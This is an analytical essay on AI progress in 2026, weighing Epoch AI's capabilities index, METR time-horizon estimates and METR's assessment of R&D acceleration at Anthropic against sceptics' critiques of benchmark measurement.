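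The data stop before Google's Gemini 4, so they can't show whether the next models returned to the trend line. Epoch AI's trend reaches 170.0 on 1 January 2027, with an interval from 166.2 to 176.4. If progress had slowed to its old pace of 6 points a year right after Fable 5, the best score would be about 165.9 by then, just below the interval. The index could therefore reveal a full return to the old pace by the new year, but probably not a partial one.

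### A time horizon forecast that looked too low after seven weeks

In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, Cotra extrapolated to the end of 2026. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by then. She forecast 24 hours instead because recent growth might have been faster, and gave a 60% chance of a result between about 15 and 40 hours.

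Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of around 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought her forecasts for software engineering were "much too conservative".

The arithmetic supports her forecast if the new estimate is roughly right. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, 12 hours in early February would become 24 by late August and about 38 by the end of December. Even at that old, slow pace, the year-end figure would be near the top of her range. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from 5.3 hours, the same pace would give 17 hours by the end of December, below her central forecast.

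This problem affects individual models much more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results in November after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

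METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, though this has not been tested. Those people would finish faster, making the tasks look shorter than they are. Recent horizon estimates would then be too short, and correcting them would strengthen the case for a speedup.

### Was the speedup temporary?

The argument that the speedup was temporary is that post-training compute could grow so fast only while it was a tiny part of the budget. Epoch AI cites one estimate that it was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and no company could sustain that growth for long afterward.

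In October 2025, Toby Ord raised doubts about the efficiency of reinforcement learning that supported the same view. The early 2026 essay on METR's data drew on both arguments to predict that growth would slow during 2026 and return fully to the old seven-month doubling time in 2027.

Such a slowdown would not undo the earlier gains. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 3.5 months doubles about seven times, while one that doubles every seven months doubles about three and a half times. Two years at the faster rate therefore makes horizons roughly ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, equivalent to about two extra years of progress at the slower rate.

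The results so far lean against a slowdown in 2026, because the index was still on its trend line in June, but they aren't enough to reject the slowdown view. Epoch AI's "much more than a year" from September 2025 has only just passed, and the essay allowed until 2027. The index's pause over the summer could be the start of a slowdown or an ordinary gap between releases.

It is also possible that the boost from post-training faded and something else replaced it. Epoch AI expected this, predicting in the same article that companies would go back to increasing total training compute, "though perhaps not for long", and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. The apparent return to larger pretraining runs with Claude Mythos Preview fits that prediction. So Epoch AI could be right that one source of growth would run out, even if growth in the best scores never slowed.

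The temporary view is hard to test with benchmark scores alone, since a steady line could reflect one lasting improvement or several short ones in a row. In the second case, progress needs a new source of gains every year or two and will continue only as long as developers keep finding them. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how much each company spent on pretraining and post-training, which the companies mostly don't publish.

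### Evidence of a second speedup at Anthropic

Anthropic was the first to report that progress in its models might have sped up again. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduces the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, the company's version of Epoch AI's index. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's public scores.

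Anthropic split the history of its best models at a breakpoint and fitted a line to each part. It tried three breakpoints, one for each of the three models before Mythos. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one.

One surprising model can produce a range that wide. Suppose a company releases a model every two months and gains 2 points each time, until the newest model gains 5. The pace has risen 2.5-fold if measured from the previous release, 1.75-fold from two releases back, and 1.5-fold from three back. These figures differ only in how many ordinary releases are averaged with the exceptional one. Anthropic therefore wrote that it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue with future models.

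Anthropic concluded that AI assistance hadn't caused the bend. It interviewed the people involved, who traced the gains to human research done without much help from the models of the time. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Outsiders can't check the interviews, and Anthropic described them as the evidence it was least able to support in public.

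By autumn, there was more data and an outside team to examine it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks with access to internal benchmark results, compute figures and about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main results:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
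|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

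METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the speedup comes from a baseline that was too low. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

The speedup is even smaller for the field as a whole, based on Epoch AI's public scores. From Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, the record rose by 14.8 points a year. From then until Fable 5, it rose by 18.2 points a year, or 1.2 times as fast. If the second period runs to mid-August instead, the rate is 14.4 points a year, slightly slower than in the first period.

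METR's data extend to October and include models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. If that description is right, progress did speed up, but the main estimate of 1.9 counts part of a one-off jump as faster growth.

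METR reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely unusually heavily on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and the result went against what many informed people expected. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

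In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite these limits and notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

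### Two speedups, or the same one twice?

One company can speed up without the frontier speeding up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by looking at each company separately. According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 doubling in pace was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no comparable speedup until late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, by about a factor of two, and then led the field, but the frontier's pace did not double twice.

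Epoch AI's scores broadly support this description:

| Company and period | Change in its best model | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 to August 2024 | GPT-4 (126.2) to GPT-4o (129.1) | 2.0 |
| OpenAI, September 2024 to August 2025 | o1-mini (136.6) to GPT-5 (150.0) | 14.8 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 to April 2026 | GPT-5 (150.0) to GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 16.5 |
| Anthropic, July 2023 to October 2024 | Claude 2 (119.5) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (134.3) | 11.5 |
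| Anthropic, October 2024 to September 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (134.3) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) | 13.5 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 to June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) to Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 22.4 |

OpenAI's pace has hardly changed since its first reasoning models. Its earliest figure is unusually low because GPT-4 was so advanced for its time. Anthropic's pace rose by about two-thirds after September 2025, but Fable 5 accounts for much of that increase. From Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to Opus 5 in July 2026, its Opus models gained 17.7 points a year, much closer to OpenAI's pace.

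nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may simply be large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. If so, AI assistance would explain much less of it than METR thinks, and it would be no more likely to repeat itself than OpenAI's was. Timing is the main difficulty for this account. Anthropic had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation depends on Anthropic having kept that training small until late in the year. That is possible, but only Anthropic's compute records could confirm it.

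The same question applies to revenue. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold.

A total can grow faster each year even when none of its parts do. Suppose one company has revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up more of the total each year. Todd considered it an open question whether Anthropic could keep up its growth rate once it had most of the revenue. The same question applies to the index now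 that Anthropic holds the record.

### Why the newest models are hard to measure

All of these estimates become less precise as the models get better, because few tests are still hard enough. On a benchmark with 100 questions and a slope of 0.1, a model that goes from 50 correct answers to 52 gains 0.8 points of capability by the index's formula, while one that goes from 95 to 97 gains 5.3 points, more than four months of progress at the current rate. Near the top, two lucky answers or two badly written questions can change the result by that much.

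Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos, which left the model's score with large error bars. In March, Cotra described METR's benchmark as nearly saturated, and attributed the wide interval for Opus 4.6 partly to that.

METR responded on 20 November with a new set of tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, wrote that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

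Timing even a few experts on a task that takes them several weeks is slow and expensive. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time tracked difficulty for AI unevenly among the existing tasks, so they recommend checking the relationship again whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks.

Models did much worse on open-ended tasks, which are not marked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its employees did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These are only two tasks, and METR chose them because they require judgement, so the results reveal little about how fast models' judgement is improving. But a model near the top of most coding benchmarks can still fail at designing tests of AI, which is a central part of METR's work.

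### What sceptics argue now

By November 2026, the more careful sceptics no longer argued that models had stopped improving. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calls real-world AI capabilities impressive but argues that they are far below what METR's chart and AI 2027 would lead people to expect.

Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about AI in their own research work. He converted models' scores on Epoch AI's index into METR-style time horizons and compared them with the horizons observed in that data. At 80% reliability, the converted horizon was 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed for the same model, and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best model on the index at the start of September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 and 9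 minutes.

The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are the fairer comparison because they use the same models on both sides. They still compare an observation with an extrapolation, since METR's tasks can't reliably measure an 80% horizon of that length. Some real tasks may also be impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing file or an instruction nobody could interpret. Naam answers this objection, among others.

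Impossible tasks can lower a model's measured 80% horizon by a surprising amount. With a β of 1 in METR's formula, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if every task is possible. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. It can do that only on tasks about a sixteenth as long as its 50% horizon, so its measured 80% horizon is a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If 19% are impossible, it is a twentieth. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of Naam's gap, though nobody has published the true share.

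Even then, the gap would matter to anyone hoping to hand work over to AI, because real work includes missing files and vague instructions. Sayash Kapoor, whose team had placed GPT-5 in the middle of the leading models, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the move towards more creative tests.

Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. This claim bears more directly on whether progress has slowed, but four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and the index itself had no new record for the first half of that period. Still, this kind of measurement was missing in 2024 and 2025, when both sides had to argue about usefulness from benchmark scores and personal impressions.
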